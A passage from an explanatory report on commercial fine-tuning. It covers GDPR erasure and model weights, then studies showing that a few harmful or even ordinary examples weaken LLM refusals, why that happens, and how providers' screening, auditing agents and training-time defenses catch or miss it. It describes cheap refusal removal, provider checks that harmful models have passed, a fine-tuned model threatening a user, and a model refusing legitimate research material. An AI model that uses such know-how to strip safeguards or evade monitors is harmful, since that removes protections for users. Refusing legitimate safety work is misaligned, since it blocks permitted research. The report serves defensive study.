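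Customers of closed services can't easily make this trade, because the noise has to be added during training, and the OpenAI, Microsoft and Google settings described earlier don't include differential privacy. A company that trains an open-weight model on its own machines can add the noise itself.

Retrieval is usually better than fine-tuning for personal details because software can check whether a user may see a customer's record before adding it to the prompt. The model has no such check once those details are in its weights.

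### Deletion requests

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has one month to respond. If a former customer sends the ticket company such a request, the company is mainly responsible for handling it, because it decided to use the data and the provider acts on its instructions. Deleting the person's tickets from the training file is simple, but dealing with the fine-tuned model is harder, and the regulation doesn't mention such models.

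Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to the system's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view. Its opinion on AI models said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board left regulators to decide case by case, and said they could order a company to erase a model developed unlawfully.

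A model fine-tuned on named customers' tickets would probably fail that test, given Amazon's warning about replay. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission went as far as requiring Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete the algorithms it had built from its users' pictures.

AWS advises customers who have trained on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the data and train again. This works only while the provider still accepts training jobs for a suitable model, and OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers lose that option on 6 January 2027. On Azure and Bedrock, too, a fine-tuned model can stay in use after training on its base model has closed. If a valid erasure request arrives after that, the customer can either block the person's details from the model's answers, which the regulator may not accept, or delete a model it cannot rebuild.

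## How small amounts of fine-tuning weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can undo part of the starting model's safety training. Training on a few examples of harmful answers can remove most of a model's refusals, and training on ordinary, harmless data often removes some.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

In October 2023, two months after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how fine-tuning affected refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own machines. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 read each answer alongside the policy and scored it from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full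 compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data, five epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama-2 took only five weight updates. OpenAI's screening did not stop any of the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs, and the researchers told the company about them before publishing.

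They also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each collection was used with its own system prompt. In both models, refusals weakened most for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

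### Newer closed models

Both of those models are old, and there are few tests of later closed models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper by Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council, cites a 2024 report by Zhan and others that 340 harmful examples removed GPT-4's refusals.

Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service. Contrary to the 2023 study, they found that the fine-tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests on average than the starting model. But when a fine-tuned version did comply, its answer was sometimes nastier than anything the starting model wrote, including a threat to kill the user for voting. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards to its service, but they couldn't separate the effect of any such safeguards from that of the training.

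In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a public dataset for writing SQL database queries. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests from the 2023 study. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 12.4% of them, or about 41. Its score on the SQL task rose from 97.5 to 100, and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, barely changed, from 86.45 to 86.40. A customer who checked only those two scores would not have noticed the increase in harmful answers.

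For well-meaning OpenAI customers, the effect of fine-tuning on refusals has ranged from a slight improvement to a loss of tens of percentage points, depending on the model and the data. The closed models in these studies are all OpenAI's. Customers who start today will mostly train Gemini or Nova models, for which there is no comparable test.

### Which data and settings cost the most

Researchers can study open-weight models more closely because they control the training. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues trained two models on three ordinary tasks. Qi was also the lead author of the 2023 study. Zhang and colleagues later used the same tasks on three newer models. The table gives the share of the 330 requests that each model answered harmfully.

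| Model | Before | After maths problems | After SQL queries | After dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | 1.5% | 3.3% | 15.4% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B (Qi and colleagues, 2024) | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5% | 7.6% | 18.5% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.1% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

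In four of the five models, fine-tuning on maths problems weakened refusals the least and fine-tuning on dialogue summaries weakened them the most. Gemma's refusals hardly changed, though that may not hold for other Gemma models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller and later model, though less than harmful data did.

The amount of data matters less than the training method, at least for small jobs. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open-weight models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, the adapter method. These are the harmfulness rates on the same 330 requests:

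| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

The 75.4% figure is alarming, but the training that produced it also degraded the model. The same 100 examples cut Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, which a careful customer would probably notice. With LoRA the score was 68.2. Microsoft uses LoRA for the OpenAI models it hosts, so the LoRA results are a better guide for customers of a closed service. They suggest that fine-tuning on a hundred examples is fairly safe, but fine-tuning on thousands may not be.

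More safety training beforehand did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 extra refusals, which brought its harmfulness rate down to zero. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

In the 2023 study, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. The evidence on epochs is mixed, so customers can't count on extra epochs to restore refusals. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, perhaps because overfitting also made the model worse at carrying out harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues, working with small Llama and Mistral models, found that the rate rose or stayed level with more epochs.

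Fraser and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training process. They had a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on those answers. It lost far less safety than when it was trained on the datasets' original answers. A model has little to learn from its own text, so the loss seems to depend on how far the examples move the model from what it would have said anyway. This is a problem for customers, who fine-tune because they want different answers.

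They also cite a 2024 study by He and others, which found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tended to do the most harm. This doesn't fit well with the table above, where maths problems did the least harm. The study compared single examples rather than whole tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

Some datasets treated as harmless are also not entirely clean. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that a content-moderation tool flagged some examples in the public datasets researchers use for these tests. Some of the weakening of refusals that researchers attribute to ordinary data may therefore come from a few bad records. A customer's large archive of real conversations could easily contain such records too.

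A few examples can restore lost refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-4.1 model again on ten examples of refusals, the smallest file OpenAI accepts. The harmfulness rate went back to zero, and the SQL score was 99.8. On the open-weight models, a single well-chosen example returned the rate to its starting level or lower. Mixing refusals into the original training file worked less well in the 2023 study. Adding 250 of them reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on Alpaca from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

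### Why so little training is enough

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which overlap.

**Refusals depend on the first few words.** In a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, the safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore look successful while changing little beyond the opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to finish it harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

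A model that would normally refuse assigns a very low probability to a compliant opening. When it is fine-tuned on harmful examples, the first few tokens of each response therefore have the highest loss and cause the largest changes to the weights. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the loss so that the first tokens could not move far. With the gain from preference fine-tuning, worked out for one token at a time, the loss for each token is:

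loss = −(2/β) × log σ(β × gain)

The update then pushes the token's probability up 2σ(−β × gain) times as much as ordinary training would. At the start the gain is zero and the factor is 1, so the update is the same as in ordinary training. Once a token is 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start (a gain of 1), the factor is 0.24 if β is 2 and 0.95 if β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest.

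After fine-tuning on the dialogue summarisation task, Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 3.2% with this loss and 23.4% with the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 4.6% and 88.9%. The summaries were almost as good with this loss, but accuracy on maths problems was 37.4%, down from 41.7% with the ordinary loss. In a closed service, only the provider could add this loss.

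The opening words of an answer don't fully explain the weakening, because putting a refusal in front of a weakened model's answers doesn't always restore its safety. When Guo and colleagues tried this on two weakened versions of Llama 3.1, the harmfulness rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the difference between harmful and harmless answers in a model's internal state becomes clearer as the answer gets longer, so the relevant information exists well past the opening even when the model doesn't act on it. Safety training can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed how preference training proceeds and suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as much as standard preference training does.

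**Refusals occupy a small part of what the model learned.** Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive Llama's outputs were to changes in its weights in different directions. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for answering science questions. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists similar findings by others, including that a small fraction of a model's neurons handles refusals and that one direction in its internal activity can control them. If so, an update that disturbs only a small part of the model can badly weaken its refusals, and repairing them also takes only a little data.

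*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) explains how fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety could make a model lose its refusals. At first, updates for a task like maths barely touch the small set of directions that matter for safety. But the loss surface is curved, so later updates bend toward those directions, and the damage grows at least with the square of the distance moved along them.

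Others doubt that there is a separate part to protect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for one in the weights, in individual layers and in the model's internal activity, and found none that was linearly distinct. The difference Guo and colleagues report is smaller by another measure, which counts 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science questions. They also report that replacing the tuned model's final-layer state with the safe model's restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is weak evidence, because the final layer's state nearly determines the next token, so copying it would restore almost any behavior.

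**Refusing competes with helping.** Developers train a model to answer some requests and refuse others, but nearly every customer fine-tunes it on examples of answers. Guo and colleagues looked at which words the model favored at each layer while it processed a harmful request. After fine-tuning, refusal words still grew stronger through the layers, but words that begin a compliant answer did so earlier and ended up stronger. Ten examples of refusals reversed the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, which suggests the model had not forgotten how to refuse.

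Wang and colleagues make a related argument that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can, under some conditions, lead it to answer harmful ones too. In their tests, ordinary data weakened refusals comparatively little, because a normal model seldom refuses ordinary requests. By this account, the main concern is customers, such as a security firm or a clinic, who fine-tune a model to stop it refusing legitimate questions.

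The experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Those answers were helpful too, yet training on them did little harm, so practice at answering isn't enough by itself. A theory by Ji and others, which *Beyond Safe Data* summarizes, may explain what else is involved. In this theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. Safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining text, so further training in any new direction lets the model return toward its behavior before safety training.

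### Do the tests overstate the loss?

The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the scoring method. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its worst score to 31.8% of the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch on Alpaca. A method that counts answers as harmful if they lack refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" flagged 44.6% of the same answers, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1.8%. When asked for a scientific article linking vaccines to autism, one fine-tuned model wrote an article that found no such link, but the phrase-matching method counted it as harmful because the model hadn't refused. The moderation tool mostly looks for toxic or explicit language, so it misses polite help with fraud.

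Phrase matching is especially unreliable for detecting refusals after fine-tuning because the model's style has changed. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) found that phrase matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models and therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

Language models that act as judges make mistakes too. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four open-weight models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. One dataset had multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, Qwen3-4B also gave one-letter answers to harmful requests, and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled many of those letters unsafe. The model's measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%,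 mostly because of these one-letter answers. The ticket company's sorting model would probably do something similar, and might answer a question about building a weapon with a category such as "billing".

On the other datasets, where the answers made sense, models lost little or no safety. Llama 3.1 8B started at 5.1%, and its most accurate versions ended at 6.9% after maths problems and 3.6% after science questions with worked reasoning. Qwen3-4B became much safer after maths problems, falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. The direction of the change could also depend on the test. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

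How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Someone comparing two safety methods on one run each could therefore easily choose the worse one.

Training on harmful examples still sharply weakens refusals. After training on ten of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.8% to 88.8% as judged by GPT-4 and from 4.6% to 77.0% as measured by phrase matching. No plausible error in the judges would explain increases that large. For newer models trained on ordinary data, estimates range from no loss of refusals to a loss of a few tens of percentage points. The GPT-4.1 result falls in the middle of that range, but it comes from one dataset and one automated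 judge.

### Why customers miss it

Customers could easily deploy a model with weaker refusals without knowing it, though there is no good figure for how often this happens. The loss and token accuracy that providers report cover only the customer's own examples. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort tickets tests it on tickets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that customers are most likely to choose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on their task, which doesn't measure refusals.

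A proper check takes an afternoon. The customer needs a few hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* uses 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones. The customer should send them to both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, using its product's system prompt, and repeat the test several times, because Fraser and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model could scold the user for a racist request on one attempt and fulfill it on the next. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because automated judges often make mistakes.

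Testing a closed model this way can lead the provider to flag the customer's account. During Fraser and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI emailed them to warn that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of ten questions in their safety test. They couldn't resolve the matter in time, so they dropped those questions. Customers who plan such a test should tell the provider first.

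Weaker refusals matter most for a model that writes freely to the public, and hardly matter for a sorting model whose output only other software reads. Suppose the ticket company sends 30,000 replies a day and one ticket in 10,000 contains a harmful request, which makes three a day. If its model complied with 12.4% of these requests, as GPT-4.1 did after SQL training, it would send about 136 harmful replies a year, where the starting model might have sent almost none. The true number could be higher or lower, because real requests will be less blunt than test requests.

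### How dangerous the answers are

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give useful help. In the 2023 study, a score of 5 means that the answer did what the user asked, but the study did not check whether the answer would work. Qi and colleagues say that judging how realistic and serious the harms are would take experts in each field. They also report that their fine-tuned models still did well on ordinary tasks and could write high-quality harmful answers, so the training hadn't simply broken them. By contrast, Fraser and colleagues describe a small Llama model that was asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner and answered with a gloomy remark about the economy, which the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

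The danger depends mainly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. A hundred examples can remove a refusal, but they add almost no knowledge of chemistry or hacking. Weakened refusals would therefore be much more worrying in a very capable model than in a small one.

A fine-tuning service adds little danger if anyone can download an equally capable model. Fraser and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith cheaply trained Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights to refuse only about 1% of harmful requests, down from all of them. Because the models were open-weight, nobody could have stopped this by closing an account. A person with bad intentions and some technical skill would therefore have little reason to attack GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, through a service that records who they are and what they upload, when they could download a recent open-weight model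 such as Amazon's Ergo and remove its refusals in private.

The comparison changes when a closed model is well ahead of the open ones. Qi and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open-weight models. That is a good reason to restrict who may train the strongest models, and so far providers have let self-serve customers tune only older or smaller ones. For the models that any paying customer can train, companies that weaken refusals by accident are probably a larger problem than customers who do it deliberately, because there are far more such companies and they aren't looking for the change.

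## How providers screen fine-tuning jobs and fine-tuned models

OpenAI and Microsoft run checks that begin before training and continue for as long as the fine-tuned model is in use. Most screen for plainly harmful text, so they are better at stopping obvious misuse than at detecting when a model gradually refuses fewer harmful requests.

### Checks before training

OpenAI may ask an organization to prove its identity before it can use certain models or features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check, which may involve official registration or tax records, and an identity check that requires an original government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one organization, which makes it harder for someone to return under another name after OpenAI closes their account. In 2025 OpenAI required this step for reinforcement fine-tuning. *OpenAI now has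 an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports one application that went through immediately.

If an organization fails, OpenAI doesn't manually override the result or give further details of the decision, and the organization can appeal only if its notice offers that option. It keeps the access it already had.

For GPT-5, Microsoft also approves each customer individually. Microsoft says that within a customer's organization, an ordinary user can train a model but only an owner can deploy it, so a second person has a chance to look at the model first.

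OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files when a job starts. Once a file passes, the customer can reuse it without waiting. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a 2025 version, describes a similar check for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If Microsoft finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer isn't charged, and an error message lists the categories. The sample message doesn't identify the records, so a company with thousands of examples would have to find them itself. The ticket company might have to do this, because angry customers sometimes write threats.

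Screening can also reject harmless files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file" and asks why. Another complains that OpenAI can block a dataset a month after accepting it. Jesson had the same trouble with standard public benchmarks. OpenAI may have a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also help people get harmful data past the screening.

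Finally, a provider can restrict a job's settings before training starts, but the published limits offer little protection. Microsoft and OpenAI require at least ten examples, and ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Microsoft caps the batch size at 256, but smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Its automatic setting makes each batch 0.2% of the training examples, so a file of 500 examples gets a batch size of one. Microsoft appears to have chosen these limits for engineering reasons rather than safety.

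### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts, propaganda and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if the model misses any of them. The job record lists the failed categories, so the customer can add training data aimed at them and try again. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. OpenAI also screens the copy of the model it saves when a customer pauses a reinforcement job.

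Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and scores the answers in the same four categories it uses for the training data. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters for other purposes. According to Microsoft, customers aren't charged for the training run if the model fails, and they can revise the data or the intended use and resubmit the job.

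The four categories in Microsoft's test don't include malware, economic harm, fraud or political campaigning, the areas where refusals weakened most in the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. OpenAI's categories for illegal acts and propaganda cover some of these areas.

Neither company's guide describes a way to appeal a rejection to a human reviewer at this stage. Microsoft's privacy rules would make an appeal difficult, because the company keeps only the test result, deployable or not. This protects the customer's data, but anyone reviewing a disputed rejection would probably have to run the test again.

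The result can also change when a customer reruns the same job. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini reran an old job with the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failed although the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two before retrying.

Some variation in results is unavoidable when a test has a fixed threshold. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and allows up to five bad answers. A model that answers badly 5% of the time will pass about 62% of such tests, and one that answers badly 10% of the time will pass about 6%. A borderline model can therefore pass one week and fail the next, and a stricter threshold would only change which models are borderline.

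The thresholds also allow a model to refuse somewhat less often after fine-tuning. After Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on database queries, it gave harmful answers to 12.4% of test requests. The model evidently passed OpenAI's test, since they could still use it.

### Live requests and account closure

Once a model is in use, the provider can check what people ask it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs more checks.

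OpenAI currently uses these restrictions for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It also monitors older models, and warned Fraser and colleagues about political campaigning while they were testing GPT-4o mini.

A business that serves the public can protect itself by sending a "safety identifier", a scrambled code for the end user, with each request. If one of the ticket company's customers keeps asking for help with a dangerous chemical, OpenAI can use the identifier to block that person. Without an identifier, the warnings count against the whole company, which can lose all access after repeated violations. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

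### What these checks can't see

A data filter that scores each record and rejects files with too many high scores does not measure the records' combined effect. Training adds up many small changes to the weights, and the sum can weaken refusals even if no single record is objectionable. Every record in the database-query file was harmless, so even a perfect record-by-record filter would have passed the file.

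Stricter filtering doesn't solve this problem, and it blocks more honest customers. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on HelpSteer, a dataset of ordinary requests, and it flagged 10.75% of the records, including some musings about death. OpenAI still accepted a fine-tuning job on HelpSteer data, so its job screening must either differ from the public tool or allow many flagged records.

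A safety test of the finished model measures the combined effect of training, but only for the questions in the test and the way they are asked. A customer's product will use a different system prompt, longer conversations, and perhaps another language, so OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests as well. A fixed test also offers little protection against someone who is deliberately trying to pass it, and researchers have trained harmful models that passed providers' checks.

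### An auditor that examines the data and both models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried replacing the fixed checks with an investigator. Egler was in a fellowship program at Anthropic, Carlini works there, and Schulman is at Thinking Machines Lab. Their auditor is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training file, the starting model and the fine-tuned model. It can do the following in any order:

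- read individual training records, or a summary of the whole file that a smaller model prepares in blocks of 100 records;
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study, either as they stand or adapted to something it noticed in the data;
- write and run its own code.

It ends with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it. The provider decides which score counts as an alarm.

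The researchers tested it on eight harmful models and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's service, and ran more than 1,400 audits. For each set of tools, they audited every model 20 times, or 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of the 160 audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false alarm rates.

| The auditor's tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
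|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and questions, with a lead auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The 56.2% is 90 of 160 audits. With all its tools, the auditor caught each of the eight harmful models at least once but missed most of them in some audits. The standard safety test did much worse on its own, which supports the point about fixed questions.

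The 1% false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The audits also covered only five models, far too few to represent the range of data that customers upload. Raising the threshold to remove the one false alarm would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

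Giving the auditor more tools also made some harmless models look worse. It gave high scores to a model trained on protein data, which it mistook for false medical information, and to one trained on insecure code written for teaching. Some alarms pointed to real faults. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. Egler and colleagues count such alarms as false because the customer meant no harm, but they describe this kind of subtle weakening by harmless data as an unsolved problem. A provider that wants to catch accidental damage would count some of these alarms as correct. The provider needs to decide whether it is looking for abuse or accidental damage before it sets a threshold, because it should close an abuser's account but help other customers repair their models.

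A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the researchers' fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. The cost matters more for small jobs like the ticket company's $5.25 training run, where even the basic audit would add almost a fifth to the cost. Reviewing ten audits, which worked much better than the basic version, would cost more than the training.

The auditor is likely to improve with better models. The researchers avoided Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than Sonnet 4, because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material, and much stronger models have come out since. But attackers would adapt once they knew how the auditor worked. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

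### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Take a provider that handles 10,000 harmless jobs a month and audits every one at the rates above. It will raise 100 false alarms a month, whatever the number of abusive jobs. The share of alarms that are real does depend on that number:

share of real alarms = (0.562 × abusive jobs) ÷ (0.562 × abusive jobs + 100)

| Abusive jobs a month | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
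|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 100 | 85% |

Half of the alarms would be real only if about 178 customers a month, or one job in 57, were abusive. Providers don't publish how much abuse they see, but the rate is probably much lower. If ten jobs a month were abusive, a provider that automatically closed every flagged account would remove about 18 honest customers for each abuser.

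Loosening the threshold makes this worse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the provider would catch an average of 6 of the ten abusive jobs instead of 5.6, but would raise 500 false alarms instead of 100.

False alarms wouldn't fall evenly on customers. In Egler and colleagues' tests, the high scores went to particular kinds of harmless data, such as code with security flaws, so a security company could be flagged nearly every time while a retailer never was. If each job instead had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a company that retrained every month would have about an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

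An alarm is still useful if it leads to a closer look instead of an automatic ban. If a reviewer needs half an hour per alarm, 100 false alarms a month take 50 hours, which a large provider can handle. But the reviewer would have to read customers' training files, and some customers chose their provider because it promised that no person would. A provider could reduce this reading by asking the lead auditor to check each alarm first.

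### Defenses during training

Besides accepting or rejecting a job based on what it detects, a provider can change the training so that an ordinary job does less damage. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on open-weight models. OpenAI's and Microsoft's fine-tuning guides don't mention using any of them, though Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added some safeguard to its service.

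Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods that a provider could use to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task leads to harmful behavior far outside it. They trained small models on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They also tested whether the models could still learn harmless tasks, because a paid service won't keep a defense for long if it ruins customers' results.

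**Constraining the update.** The provider adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(fine-tuned model, starting model)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If the fine-tuning uses an adapter, the penalty takes little extra memory, because the provider can get the starting model's predictions by switching the adapter off. The penalty prevented broad misalignment. But it applies to every change in behavior, including the ones the customer is paying for, and models trained with it did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required answers unlike their usual ones.

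**Supplying the bad trait during training.** The provider records the model's internal activity while it answers as an "evil" assistant and as a helpful one, then averages the difference. It adds that difference to the model's activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. A simpler version puts an instruction to misbehave in the system prompt during training. Adding the difference prevented misalignment very well in supervised fine-tuning but could stop a model from learning its task at all in reinforcement fine-tuning. The prompt worked well on a model with 32 billion weights and less well on one with 7 billion.

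**Mixing in harmless examples.** When the researchers added randomly chosen harmless conversations to the customer's file, the model still learned its task. Misalignment fell only moderately, though, and more answers were incoherent, especially with large additions.

Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by choosing the added examples carefully. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on other data, then compared how well those models and the safe model predicted each candidate answer:

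score = (average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the safe model) ÷ (loss of the safe model + a small constant)

Suppose the safe model's loss is 1.0 on each of two candidate examples. If the misaligned models' average loss is 3.0 on the first and 1.2 on the second, the scores are about 2 and 0.2. The provider adds the first example to the training data because a model drifting toward misalignment would predict it poorly and training on it counteracts the drift. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they made the model answer ordinary questions incoherently.

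The method increases the customer's training in proportion to the number of examples added, and it requires the provider to build and keep a set of bad models for comparison.

**Watching internal activity.** *CANARY* (2026) proposes detecting harmful fine-tuning from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. According to the paper, harmful training leaves a trace in the hidden states before the model writes anything harmful, even when only a small percentage of the training examples are bad. The check needs two passes over a set of unlabeled prompts and generates no text, so it should take much less compute than an audit. A provider could run it on every saved checkpoint and send only the suspicious ones to an auditor. If harmful jobs are rare, though, most of the flagged checkpoints could still be false alarms.

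### Repair afterwards

A provider can also leave the customer's training unchanged and restore the model's refusals afterward. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of repair with several other defenses on Llama-2 7B, after training it on the database-query task. The table gives the share of test requests that the model answered harmfully, its score on the customer's task and its MMLU (general-knowledge) score, which was 45.8 before training.

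| Defense | When applied | Harmful answers | Task score | MMLU | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | |
| Hardening the model against disturbances | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 45.1 | 65 minutes |
| Mixing in safety examples | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 | 12 minutes |
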